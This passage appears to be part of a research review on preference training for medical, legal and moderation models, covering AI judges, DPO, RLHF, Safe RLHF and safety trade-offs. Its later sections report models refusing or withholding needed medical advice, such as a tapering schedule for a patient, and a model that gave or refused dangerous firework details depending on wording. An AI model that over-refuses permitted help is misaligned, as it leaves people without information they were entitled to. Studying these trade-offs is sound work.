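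Szymanski and colleagues compared ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists with a GPT-4 judge. For each of 25 questions in their field, the experts chose between answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Dietitians agreed with each other on the better answer 75% of the time and with the judge 64% of the time. For psychologists, the figures were 72% and 60%. Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement with each group by four percentage points, a change that could come from a single question out of 25.

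The written reasons are more informative than these small differences. Experts rejected answers for giving outdated diet advice or suggesting a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, problems the AI judge often overlooked. The judge tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted short answers that a worried client could follow. When Szymanski and colleagues asked lay people the same questions, the lay people agreed significantly more with the ordinary judge than with the one told to act as an expert. The researchers had suspected that AI judges share lay preferences because lay people supply most RLHF data. The result fits that idea, but they did not compare judges trained on different people's feedback.

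Other studies report closer agreement between AI judges and experts, though it varies by task. A review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), cites 90% agreement for a panel of three AI judges that used a rubric to mark answers about lung cancer. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports that strong AI judges nearly matched the agreement of individual physicians on German clinical questions. Borgohain and Mariathas note that HealthBench's makers found agreement of 55% to 75% both among physicians and between physicians and the AI grader.

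Average agreement between an AI judge and physicians can hide large differences between criteria. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), a Gemini judge and a physician checked 500 medical answers for several kinds of error. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.76 for confident errors but only 0.42 for misapplied medical terms. Training against that judge would give a much less reliable signal about terminology than about confident errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking an AI judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

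AI judges can also be consistently too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether answers showed appropriate uncertainty when a case lacked important details. Of 50 answers, one independent clinician accepted 52% and another accepted 70%. Four AI judges had acceptance rates 14 to 32 percentage points higher than the stricter clinician's. Combining the judges' verdicts did not improve validity because the judges shared this leniency.

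## Measured effects on relevance and accuracy in medicine and other fields

Studies of preference training in medicine, travel, content moderation and law seldom measure both whether answers suit their users better and whether they contain fewer errors. A hospital training a model for its doctors and patients needs to know both. The preferences in these studies also often come from AI models or answer keys rather than people.

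### Invented examinations in radiology reports

Chest X-ray reports often compare the new image with an older one. A model trained on these reports learns to write that a shadow has grown or that the heart is "unchanged", even when it is given only one image. These comparisons are false, and they also make the report less useful, because "unchanged" doesn't tell the doctor whether the heart is a normal size.

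*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to suppress references to prior exams that the model had made up. The model combined an image encoder with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and had already learned to write reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays.

To make the preference pairs, GPT-4 edited 19,806 real reports to remove mentions of earlier examinations. For example, it changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present", and it deleted lines that contained only a comparison, such as "Cardiac size is unchanged". Each edited report served as the preferred answer and its original as the rejected one.

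Most lines are the same in both versions of a report. The researchers worried that standard DPO would penalise correct lines just because they appeared in the rejected version, so they also tried giving the unchanged lines half weight or no weight. As a control, they ran SFT on the edited reports.

The table shows the results. RadCliQ is an automatic score designed to match radiologists' opinions of a report, and lower scores are better. For the last column, a radiologist or radiology resident checked reports for errors serious enough to affect the patient's treatment.

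| Training | Lines per report that mention an earlier exam | RadCliQ | Reports with a serious error (33 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.34 | 1.39 | 64% |
| SFT on edited reports | 1.28 | 1.01 | 61% |
| Standard DPO | 0.42 | 1.34 | 64% |
| DPO, unchanged lines at half weight | 0.28 | 1.42 | 85% |
| DPO, unchanged lines at no weight | 0.39 | 1.36 | 70% |

DPO cut the invented comparisons by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, while SFT hardly changed them. SFT may have done poorly because its training reports were only partly cleaned. By Banerjee and colleagues' own counts, GPT-4 missed about 40% of the references, so the edited reports still had about 1.2 such lines each, and a model that imitated them perfectly would write about as many. DPO learns from the difference between the original and edited reports, so it can push the number lower. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that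 better data alone cannot eliminate the invented comparisons, but SFT on thoroughly cleaned reports might have done much better.

Half weight on the unchanged lines gave the largest reduction, but the experts found serious errors in 28 of 33 reports, up from 21. The paper describes this as slightly worse clinical accuracy. An automatic measure of clinical content also fell significantly across all 1,383 test cases, so the small expert sample is not the only evidence of harm. The cause is unclear, because half weight lies between the other two settings and did worse than both. Chance differences between training runs may be partly responsible.

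The result for standard DPO is better supported: it reduced invented comparisons 3.2-fold without changing the rate of serious errors. *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as an example of removing invented comparisons while maintaining clinical accuracy. That is a fair summary for standard DPO, but nearly two thirds of its reports still contained a serious error.

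SFT gave by far the best RadCliQ score, but the experts found serious errors in only one fewer report than before. The automatic score may partly reward wording that resembles real reports. The expert ratings are also limited because only one person read each report. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, note that evaluations of medical text often rely on a single evaluator and researchers don't always report how closely raters agree.

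### Four clinical tasks

In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether DPO helps with more general clinical work than the one narrow behavior Banerjee and colleagues targeted. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on each task with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then applied DPO to the best SFT model.

The models' first task was to decide whether a description fitted a urinary tract infection, and the second was to answer medical exam questions without multiple-choice options. The third was to summarise a discharge note in two or three sentences for a physician. The fourth was to sort patients' messages by urgency and by whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply.

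The table gives F1 scores for the sorting tasks. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that belong in a category with the share of that category's cases that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Task and measure | Llama 3: original / SFT / SFT and DPO | Mistral: original / SFT / SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection, F1 | 0.63 / 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.73 / 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Exam questions, correct answers | 7% / 28% / 36% | 22% / 33% / 40% |
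| Summaries, rating from 1 to 5 | 4.11 / 4.21 / 4.34 | 3.93 / 3.98 / 4.08 |
| Who should reply, F1 | 0.55 / 0.58 / 0.74 | 0.49 / 0.52 / 0.66 |
| Urgency, F1 | 0.81 / 0.79 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.87 / 0.85 |

(For Mistral's score after SFT on who should reply, the paper's abstract gives 0.52 and its results section 0.58. The reported P value, above 0.99, fits the smaller change better.)

The exam questions are the clearest test of factual accuracy. At least two physicians graded each answer against the official key, and they agreed on 97.2% of questions. DPO raised accuracy by eight percentage points for Llama 3 and seven for Mistral, on top of larger gains from SFT. The rejected answers used in DPO were wrong options chosen at random from the original questions, so these improvements did not come from anyone's preferences.

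The summaries come closest to testing domain relevance, because a good summary gives a physician the information she needs. But GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and rated the results, while an older Llama 2 model wrote the rejected ones, so the higher ratings may show only that the models learned to write more like GPT-4. A single rating also doesn't distinguish hallucination from omission, which Croxford and colleagues list as separate criteria for medical summaries. Either could be dangerous, since a summary might add a drug the patient never took or leave out her warfarin.

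One physician on the research team labeled all the patient messages and excluded any that were ambiguous, so the test was probably easier than a real inbox. DPO clearly improved both models' choices of who should reply. It improved urgency scores for Llama 3 but not for Mistral.

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while DPO produces deeper comprehension because it trains the model on wrong answers as well as right ones. Their results on choosing who should reply to a message fit this explanation poorly. That task has only two possible labels, so the rejected answer adds no information once the right one is known, yet it was one of the tasks where DPO helped most.

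The extra round of training is another possible explanation. The researchers also tried more settings for DPO than for SFT, which gave them more chances to find a good one for DPO. But they stopped SFT when its validation error levelled off, so the SFT models are less likely to have been undertrained. A second round of SFT on the same examples would have helped separate these explanations, but the study did not include one.

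### Medical training without a separate SFT stage

Developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning because a pretrained model seldom produces answers good enough to reward. *HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether medical training needs this stage. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model, on 10,000 multiple-choice questions with answer keys and 10,000 open-ended clinical tasks with rubrics. GPT-5 Chat wrote the tasks and rubrics from published case reports, and a small AI grader applied the rubrics during training.

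One study compared ordinary reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It also proposed a fourth method, OnePO, which uses a stronger model's answers during reinforcement learning instead of training the model to imitate them beforehand. For each question, the model writes eight answers. The stronger model's answer replaces one of them only if it scores higher than all eight, so it is used less often as the trained model improves.

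OnePO also changes how the model learns from those outside answers. Let π be the probability the model gives to a token and A the answer's advantage. SFT changes the model in proportion to ∇log π, the direction that makes the token more likely. Earlier methods that mixed outside answers into reinforcement learning used A · π · ∇log π. If the stronger model names a drug that the trained model gives a probability of 0.0001, the factor π makes the update 10,000 times smaller. OnePO removes this factor for tokens with a probability below 0.1 in answers with a positive advantage. Above 0.1, it uses the ordinary GRPO update.

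In the table, HealthBench is the set of health conversations graded with physicians' rubrics, and the other three tests are multiple-choice exams. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied the example answers for the last three rows.

| Training | HealthBench | Medbullets | MMLU-Pro, medical | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 22.1 | 30.7 | 41.2 | 11.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 59.8 | 48.1 | 75.0 | 20.0 |
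| SFT only | 36.8 | 56.6 | 71.0 | 17.2 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 64.5 | 63.5 | 80.0 | 22.5 |
| OnePO | 67.2 | 65.2 | 82.0 | 25.9 |

Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised the HealthBench score by almost 28 points and the exam scores by five to nine points. When the example answers came from GPT-5 Chat, reinforcement learning again raised the scores on HealthBench and two of the exams, but the MedXpertQA score barely changed, from 21.7 to 21.5.

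OnePO did slightly better than the usual two-stage training on every test, so a separate supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage does not seem necessary. The example answers used in SFT still helped, however. OnePO also used them, and the model trained without them scored 17 points lower on Medbullets.

Another set of runs used OnePO with different rewards, and GPT-5 Chat supplied the example answers.

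| Reward | HealthBench | Medbullets | MMLU-Pro, medical | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer keys only | 24.2 | 64.5 | 80.5 | 24.8 |
| Rubrics only | 63.7 | 44.8 | 67.0 | 12.5 |
| Both | 65.4 | 64.0 | 81.2 | 24.9 |

Training on answer keys more than doubled the Medbullets score but barely improved open-ended answers. Training on rubrics had nearly the opposite effect, although the resulting model still scored above the pretrained model's 30.7 on Medbullets. Measuring only exam accuracy or only the quality of open-ended answers would therefore mislead a developer about either model. The model trained on both had twice as much training data as each of the others, so its small advantage on HealthBench might not come from combining the rewards.

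The finished models show a similar gap. HuatuoGPT-3-27B, trained with OnePO on more data, scored 71.4 on HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks for clinicians, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5. On MedXpertQA, HuatuoGPT scored 48.1 and Astra scored 64.4. The smaller model appears to write answers that match physicians' rubrics better but to have less of the knowledge needed for difficult cases. Length is unlikely to explain its lead on HealthBench Professional, because the test deducts about three points for every extra 1,000 characters. However, its training rubrics followed the HealthBench format, so it was trained for this kind of grading.

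None of these tests counts the false claims in a free-text answer. The scores also depend on AI graders. A doctor marked 200 individual criteria, and the doctor's agreement (kappa) was 0.72 with the GPT-4.1 grader used for HealthBench and 0.62 with the grader used in training.

In a smaller experiment, Chen, Xie and colleagues invented a drug called AHA-Medicine and trained models on an example answer that praised it as the most powerful medicine of 2026. Repeating this claim earned half a point, and recognising that the drug was fictitious earned a full point. With reinforcement learning alone, the model never mentioned the drug and so earned nothing. After SFT and reinforcement learning, the model kept repeating the false claim, while OnePO reached the full reward. The experiment used a single question, but it shows that a model can keep a falsehood learned from a demonstration even when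 the reward favours correcting it.

### Correct decisions with unreliable explanations

Companies that moderate online content need correct decisions, and often explanations that reviewers can check. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta trained Qwen models to decide whether content violated written policies. They used GRPO without a KL penalty and rewarded decisions that matched an expert's label.

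On one of three tasks, reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised the share of correct decisions from 72% to 82%. Liu and colleagues also asked each model the same questions 32 times. The share of questions answered correctly in at least half of the attempts rose from 77% before reinforcement learning to 83% after it. They interpret the results as a sign that training mainly makes the model choose correct answers more consistently and adds little new ability, which matches the optimal-policy formula.

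The explanations did not improve in the same way. When the reward covered only the decision, they shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Their measured error rate fell, but Liu and colleagues attribute this to the shorter texts.

When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, the model increasingly ignored or misread the instructions in its explanations. When they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first, the explanations kept their structure but contained more unsupported claims. Some of these claims were plausible arguments for the correct decision but had no basis in the policy.

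Liu and colleagues call the second fault "factuality hallucination", but they mainly checked claims against the policy in the prompt, so the fault is closer to what other researchers call a lack of faithfulness. AI models did the checking, and the paper shows the results only as curves, so the direction of the trade-off is clearer than its size.

The *HuatuoGPT-3* results support the first finding. On IFEval, a general test of instruction-following, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone scored 55.3, SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 48.8, and reinforcement learning alone scored 37.7. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have weakened instruction-following even after SFT. OnePO mostly avoided this decline, scoring 54.2. A medical model that ignores instructions is less relevant to its users even if it has extensive medical knowledge. For example, it may write a page when a doctor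 asks for one line.

Liu and colleagues tried to improve the explanations by rewarding their length and having an AI judge score the reasoning against a rubric. On one task, adding the rubric to the other rewards raised Qwen3-8B's F1 score from 0.49 to 0.61 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 0.54 to 0.60, though the confidence intervals overlap for both models. F1 scores measure only the decisions, so they don't show whether the explanations became more faithful.

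### Travel advice and law

In *A Comparison of LLM Fine-tuning Methods and Evaluation Metrics*, Meyer, Singh and colleagues (2024) built a travel chatbot from Reddit posts. They trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with two supervised methods: QLoRA, which trains a small add-on to a compressed model, and RAFT, which teaches a model to answer from retrieved documents and ignore irrelevant ones. They then applied RLHF to the most successful version, Mistral with RAFT, which produced the best model in the study.

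Because RLHF came last and used a single starting model, the comparison is better suited to isolating its effect than a comparison of two finished chatbots. But the main findings show only an overall improvement and don't separate relevance from accuracy. High ratings are better evidence that the advice was relevant than that it was correct, because travellers can easily tell whether an itinerary suits a family with small children but may not know whether a museum is open on Mondays.

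Meyer and colleagues found that standard language metrics and a set of measures for retrieval systems did not match people's judgements, while GPT-4's ratings came closest. Another of their measures compares the meaning of an answer with that of an expert's "golden answer". An itinerary with the wrong opening time could still score well on such a comparison, because almost everything else in it would match.

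To test OnePO outside medicine, Chen, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 multiple-choice legal questions, with a reward for choosing the correct option. Reinforcement learning alone raised the model's score from 18.6 to 46.5 on LexEval, a Chinese legal benchmark, and from 41.8 to 60.8 on LawBench, another legal benchmark. Running SFT before reinforcement learning raised the scores to 50.7 on LexEval and 64.5 on LawBench, and OnePO raised them to 51.9 and 67.4.

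These are large gains in accuracy, but the study does not give scores for SFT alone, so we can't tell how much reinforcement learning adds. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and lawyers did not rate the answers. A benchmark score also doesn't show whether the model would tell a client facing eviction which deadline applies to her and what to do before it passes.

### How far these results come from human feedback

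None of these studies isolates the effect of people's preferences on factual accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues, Savage and colleagues, and Chen, Xie and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of a training method, because they compared it with SFT on much the same material. But the preferences for the radiology reports came from GPT-4, and most of the rewards in the other two studies came from answer keys or AI-written rubrics. The medical gains from FactTune and PatientEase also relied mainly on automatic checks and AI ratings.

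The patient messages in the study by Savage and colleagues are the nearest exception, because a physician decided which answers were right. However, SFT and DPO used the same labels, so the improvement after SFT came from using those labels differently, not from new human judgement. The physician also assigned categories instead of choosing between two written answers, as labellers do in ordinary RLHF.

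Meyer and colleagues applied RLHF, but their main findings don't show what happened to accuracy. The table lists what each study measured. A dash means the study did not measure that quality separately or did not report it separately in its main findings.

| Study | Model and training data | Source of feedback | Who judged the results | Relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | Llama 2 7B with an image encoder; 19,806 X-ray reports | GPT-4's edits | Automatic scores; one expert per report for 33 cases | — | 3.2 to 4.8 times fewer invented comparisons; serious errors in 64% to 85% of reports, compared with 64% before |
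| Savage and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B; fewer than 5,000 examples per task | Answer keys, GPT-4 and physicians | Physicians for exam answers; GPT-4 for summaries | Summary ratings up 0.10 to 0.13 points after DPO | Correct exam answers up 7 to 8 percentage points after DPO |
| *HuatuoGPT-3*, medicine | Qwen3-8B-Base; 20,000 questions and tasks | Answer keys and AI-graded rubrics | Answer keys and AI graders | HealthBench up 28 points when reinforcement learning followed SFT | Exam scores up 5 to 9 points |
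| *HuatuoGPT-3*, law | Qwen3-4B-Base; 10,000 exam questions | Answer keys | Legal benchmarks | — | Up 19 to 28 points with reinforcement learning alone |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen models; a few hundred posts per task | Expert labels, with AI-graded rubrics in some runs | Expert labels for decisions; AI judges for explanations | Worse instruction-following without SFT | Correct decisions up from 72% to 82% on one task; more unsupported claims in explanations |
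| Meyer and colleagues | Mistral 7B with retrieval; Reddit travel posts | RLHF with a reward model | People, GPT-4 and automatic metrics | — (best overall after RLHF) | — |

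## Whether training for safety costs accuracy

Developers also train general-purpose assistants to avoid causing harm, which can make their answers less useful. Suppose the patient on warfarin writes that she took two tablets this morning instead of one, pastes in the leaflet and asks what to do. One model misreads the leaflet because training on human preferences weakened its reading comprehension. Researchers call this kind of lost capability an alignment tax. Another model refuses to answer because the message describes an overdose. A third only tells her to consult a professional, when she needs to know whether to take tomorrow's tablet and which signs of bleeding are an emergency.

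The refusal and the vague reply contain no false statements, so a test that only counts errors would miss both.

### What InstructGPT lost and recovered

Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made their models worse than GPT-3 on several public tests. SQuAD consists of questions about a passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer. DROP requires counting or comparing figures in a passage. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description, and in another test it translates French sentences into English. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models, first without example questions in the prompt and then with them.

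| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT (PPO with pretraining text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.3 / 69.8 | 57.7 / 65.9 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 / 35.3 | 15.8 / 35.9 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 / 79.1 | 75.3 / 74.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |
| French to English | 38.9 / 39.9 | 36.9 / 35.1 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |

SQuAD and DROP scores measure word overlap with the expected answer, so wordier replies may explain part of the loss. If the expected answer is "25 to 44", the correct reply "25 to 44 age group" scores 75. The DROP results fit this explanation, since the SFT model scored almost 12 points below GPT-3 without examples but slightly above it with examples to copy. The PPO model still scored more than 7 points below GPT-3 with examples, so wording is probably not the whole cause.

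To repair the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the PPO objective:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT) + γ · E[log π(z)].

Here z is a passage of pretraining text, and γ is the weight given to predicting it. Training used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote during PPO, which doubled the training time.

Increasing the KL penalty would be simpler than mixing in pretraining text. The researchers tried a larger penalty on their 1.3-billion-parameter model, measuring divergence from GPT-3 and raising β to 100 times its usual value. SQuAD and DROP scores never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. The scores probably didn't recover because the KL penalty compares the models only on answers to customers' prompts, so it protects other skills only indirectly. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of language.

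Adding pretraining text to PPO training raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's and brought the SQuAD score level with GPT-3's when the prompt included examples. Translation scores stayed three to five points below GPT-3's. The DROP score without examples hardly improved, but most of its shortfall against GPT-3 was already present in the SFT model. Adding the text also reduced truthfulness somewhat, since the PPO model trained without it scored higher on TruthfulQA.

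Preference training in general causes these losses. OpenAI had not trained InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests, and the model offered tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained Anthropic's models to be both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers asked the models for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful one.

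Judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which reply was less harmful, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance on helpfulness. Larger reward models handled a mixture of the two better. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one.

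The conflict also appeared in the assistants' answers. Early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and scores well for harmlessness. The crowdworkers had also picked the worse reply each time, so the models learned what to avoid but did not see a very good answer to a difficult request. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

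Bai and colleagues found that the alignment tax depended on model size. They averaged scores on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. Small models scored worse after RLHF, while the two largest, with about 13 and 52 billion parameters, scored better when the prompt had no examples and about the same when it did. One possible reason is that people mostly compared replies from 52-billion-parameter models, which may have made the reward less suitable for small ones.

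Bai and colleagues conclude that RLHF does almost no harm to the performance of large models. Their largest models improved on six of the seven tests but not on TriviaQA, which is the most direct test of recalling facts from memory because most of the others offer a choice of answers. The support for their conclusion is therefore weakest for factual recall.

Model size can't be the whole explanation either. PPO without pretraining text lowered the HellaSwag score of OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, while Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model improved on the same test.

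On TruthfulQA, RLHF helped the large models, and the gain grew with size. The instructions for crowdworkers had suggested that "lying isn't helpful", which may have contributed. The result shows that training for harmlessness is compatible with greater truthfulness, but the models were trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the harmlessness data. Neither does the Harvard experiment by Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, which used Anthropic's comparisons and found lower truthfulness.

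Bai and colleagues also tested two specialised skills. Adding comparisons of summaries to the training data did not make large reward models worse at judging summaries or conversations, but the test did not measure how well models write summaries. RLHF on ordinary conversation modestly improved the programming of large models that had already trained on Python code, but made small ones worse. Giving the original code model a good prompt worked slightly better than RLHF.

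### A limit on expected harm

A single reward model has to combine helpfulness and harm in one number. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains two models instead. The reward model, r, scores helpfulness, and a cost model, C, learns from separate comparisons to give more harmful answers higher scores. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)], subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0,

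with a limit on KL divergence as before. In practice, the program maximises E[r(x, y)] − λ · E[C(x, y)]. The multiplier λ acts as a price on harm. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, while the average is under it. The optimal-policy formula still applies, with r − λC in place of r.

Suppose the patient who took two tablets could get a specific answer with a reward of 2 and a cost of 0.5, or a vague one with a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1. With λ at 0.5, the specific answer scores 1.75 and the vague one 1.0. With λ at 2, they score 1.0 and 2.5. The vague answer scores higher whenever λ is above 1. But if the people who labelled the cost data had counted missing advice as harm, the vague answer might also have a cost of 0.5, and then it would score lower at every value of λ.

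Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from a sample, so a model can appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a margin for this during training and then test the finished model on prompts they had set aside. With a limit of zero, the model passes only if

average cost + t · s/√m ≤ 0,

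where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test prompts, and t depends on how much risk of error the developer accepts. For a 10% risk, t is about 1.28. If the average cost is −0.05 and s is 2, the left side is about −0.01 with 4,000 prompts, so the model passes. With 1,000 prompts it is about 0.03, and the method returns no model at all.

In 30 trials with a small Qwen model and an allowed failure rate of 10%, the method never returned an unsafe model. A method that failed 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of getting through 30 trials without a failure. In a separate test of five safety limits, Safe RLHF failed at the two strictest and the new method passed at all five, though the researchers ran each setting only once.

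The added caution did not seem to make answers less helpful. GPT-4 compared the answers a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave to 100 prompts under each method. It rated the new method's answers more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It rated them less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

The guarantee covers only the average score from the cost model. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, so the average can be low even when an answer is dangerous. The zero point is also doubtful, because Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which doesn't determine which score means "harmless". Safe RLHF added terms to the loss to separate the scores of harmful and harmless answers. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in training.

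The study measures helpfulness and harm but not factual accuracy. A confident answer with the wrong warfarin dose could score high on reward and low on cost if neither scoring model detected the error.

### Refusals of harmless questions

Safety training often pairs harmful requests with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that models then learn to associate refusal with the harmless wording in those requests. A patient's question about an overdose, for example, shares many words with a request for help in poisoning someone.

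Some false refusals also come from how developers word the training answers, and reducing them need not make a model less safe. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated refusals into a stock statement, such as an apology, and the reason for refusing. Models trained only on the reasons refused fewer harmless questions, such as where to shoot a good photo, and remained about as safe.

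Harmful passages in retrieved documents can also make a model refuse a harmless question. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found this in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, which tested models that answer from such documents, including on medical and chemical questions. Such refusals are a particular problem for medicine, where a reliable document about a drug may describe how people misuse it.

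Models vary widely in how often they refuse harmless instructions. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), 72 models refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions to a robotic health attendant, and one refused 57%. Overall, models that obeyed fewer harmful instructions did not refuse noticeably more harmless ones. Within some model families that obeyed few harmful instructions, however, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless ones. Comparisons within a family are more informative about training, because models from different developers differ in many other ways. The study measured compliance with instructions, not factual accuracy.

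*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found the reverse problem when it tested models on medical questions accompanied by false evidence. The evidence often misled the models, and an AI judge found no refusals in a random sample of 1,600 answers. When the evidence misled a model, a refusal would sometimes have been better.

### Medical advice that models withhold

A model can also answer but leave out information the patient needs. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) describes unnecessary suppression of accurate information as a loss of truthfulness "by omission", which is a broader definition of truthfulness than most studies use.

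*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) measured omissions in models' responses to 60 clinical scenarios. In one, a patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative, for three years. Her psychiatrist has retired, her GP won't prescribe the drug, and she has ten days of tablets left. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so she asks how to reduce the dose. Claude Opus refused to give her a schedule in all five attempts, but gave one every time when a psychiatrist asked about the same case.

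The refusals still included useful warnings against stopping suddenly, descriptions of emergency signs and suggestions for getting a temporary prescription. Ten days is also too short for a safe full withdrawal, and no guideline endorses the particular schedule in the benchmark's reference answer. But the patients in Gringras's scenarios have already had trouble getting ordinary care, so advising them to see a doctor doesn't fully solve their problem.

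Gringras scored harmful statements and harmful omissions separately. Across 22 pairs of scenarios, all five models he could compare left out more for the patient than for the doctor. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average difference in omission harm was 0.38 in a detailed evaluation by Claude Opus and 0.22 in scores from a separate AI judge, Gemini. In a smaller set of audited pairs, models completed essential steps that were likely to trigger caution, such as giving a dose schedule, 13.1 percentage points less often for patients than for doctors. The difference on other steps was not significant. This pattern suggests the models withheld information they had.

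The evidence that safety training causes this gap is weaker. Gringras found no relation between the size of a model's gap and how much safety training it had, though five models are too few to be conclusive. The patient's and doctor's versions differed in wording and clinical details as well as in who was asking. The scenarios had also made several models cautious in earlier trials, so the results don't show how often patients meet the problem.

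The scoring is uncertain. Claude Opus graded its own answers in the detailed evaluation, and Gemini put Claude Opus's gap at only 0.06. Gemini gave a score of zero to 86.6% of the answers that Claude Opus marked as harmful omissions. Two physicians' scores matched Gemini's about as closely as they matched each other's, or more closely. Gringras blames Gemini's rubric, which treats a refusal as nearly harmless if it refers the patient to usable help. Other clinicians might reasonably prefer that rubric for some cases.

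*IatroBench* measures harm rather than truth, so a wholly true answer can score badly for what it leaves out. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) also measures potential harm to patients, using real consultations. Gringras cites its finding that omissions made up 76.6% of clinical errors across 31 models. The answers were for physicians, so caution towards patients can't explain most of the omissions. A model may omit a test because it fails to identify the patient's need for one.

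### Rewarding safe partial answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending mainly on what the user seemed to intend. One of them, o3, gave full technical details for igniting a firework material at a distance when the request sounded neutral, but refused a differently worded request for the same information.

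The newer training rewards the answer itself:

reward = h × s.

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The helpfulness score, h, can be high for a direct answer or for useful alternatives, and s measures compliance with the safety policy. The reward is h multiplied by s. Suppose a full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0.18, 0.10 and 0.60, so training favours the explanation. The product gives a clearly unsafe answer no reward, however helpful it is, whereas a weighted sum could still reward it. The product also applies to each answer separately, unlike a limit on average harm.

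Yuan and colleagues compared two models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The models were matched except that one was trained to refuse and the other was trained with the new reward. The new reward made answers safer when a request had both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on plainly harmless or malicious requests. Answers also became more helpful, and the remaining safety failures were less severe.

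An AI model graded the answers for safety and helpfulness but did not grade their accuracy separately. The helpfulness averages include only safe answers, so the two models' averages may cover somewhat different prompts.

This method can replace a refusal with a vague answer. In response to the firework request, GPT-5 gave no figures and pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data. That is more useful than a bare refusal, but a licensed professional who needed the figures would still have to find them elsewhere.

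Other researchers penalise caution directly. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), an AI judge scores each answer to a harmless prompt from 0 (fully helpful) to 10 (a complete and condescending refusal). The reward is 1 minus a tenth of that score. A useful answer with a brief disclaimer scores 2 and earns 0.8, while a polite refusal scores 9 and earns 0.1.

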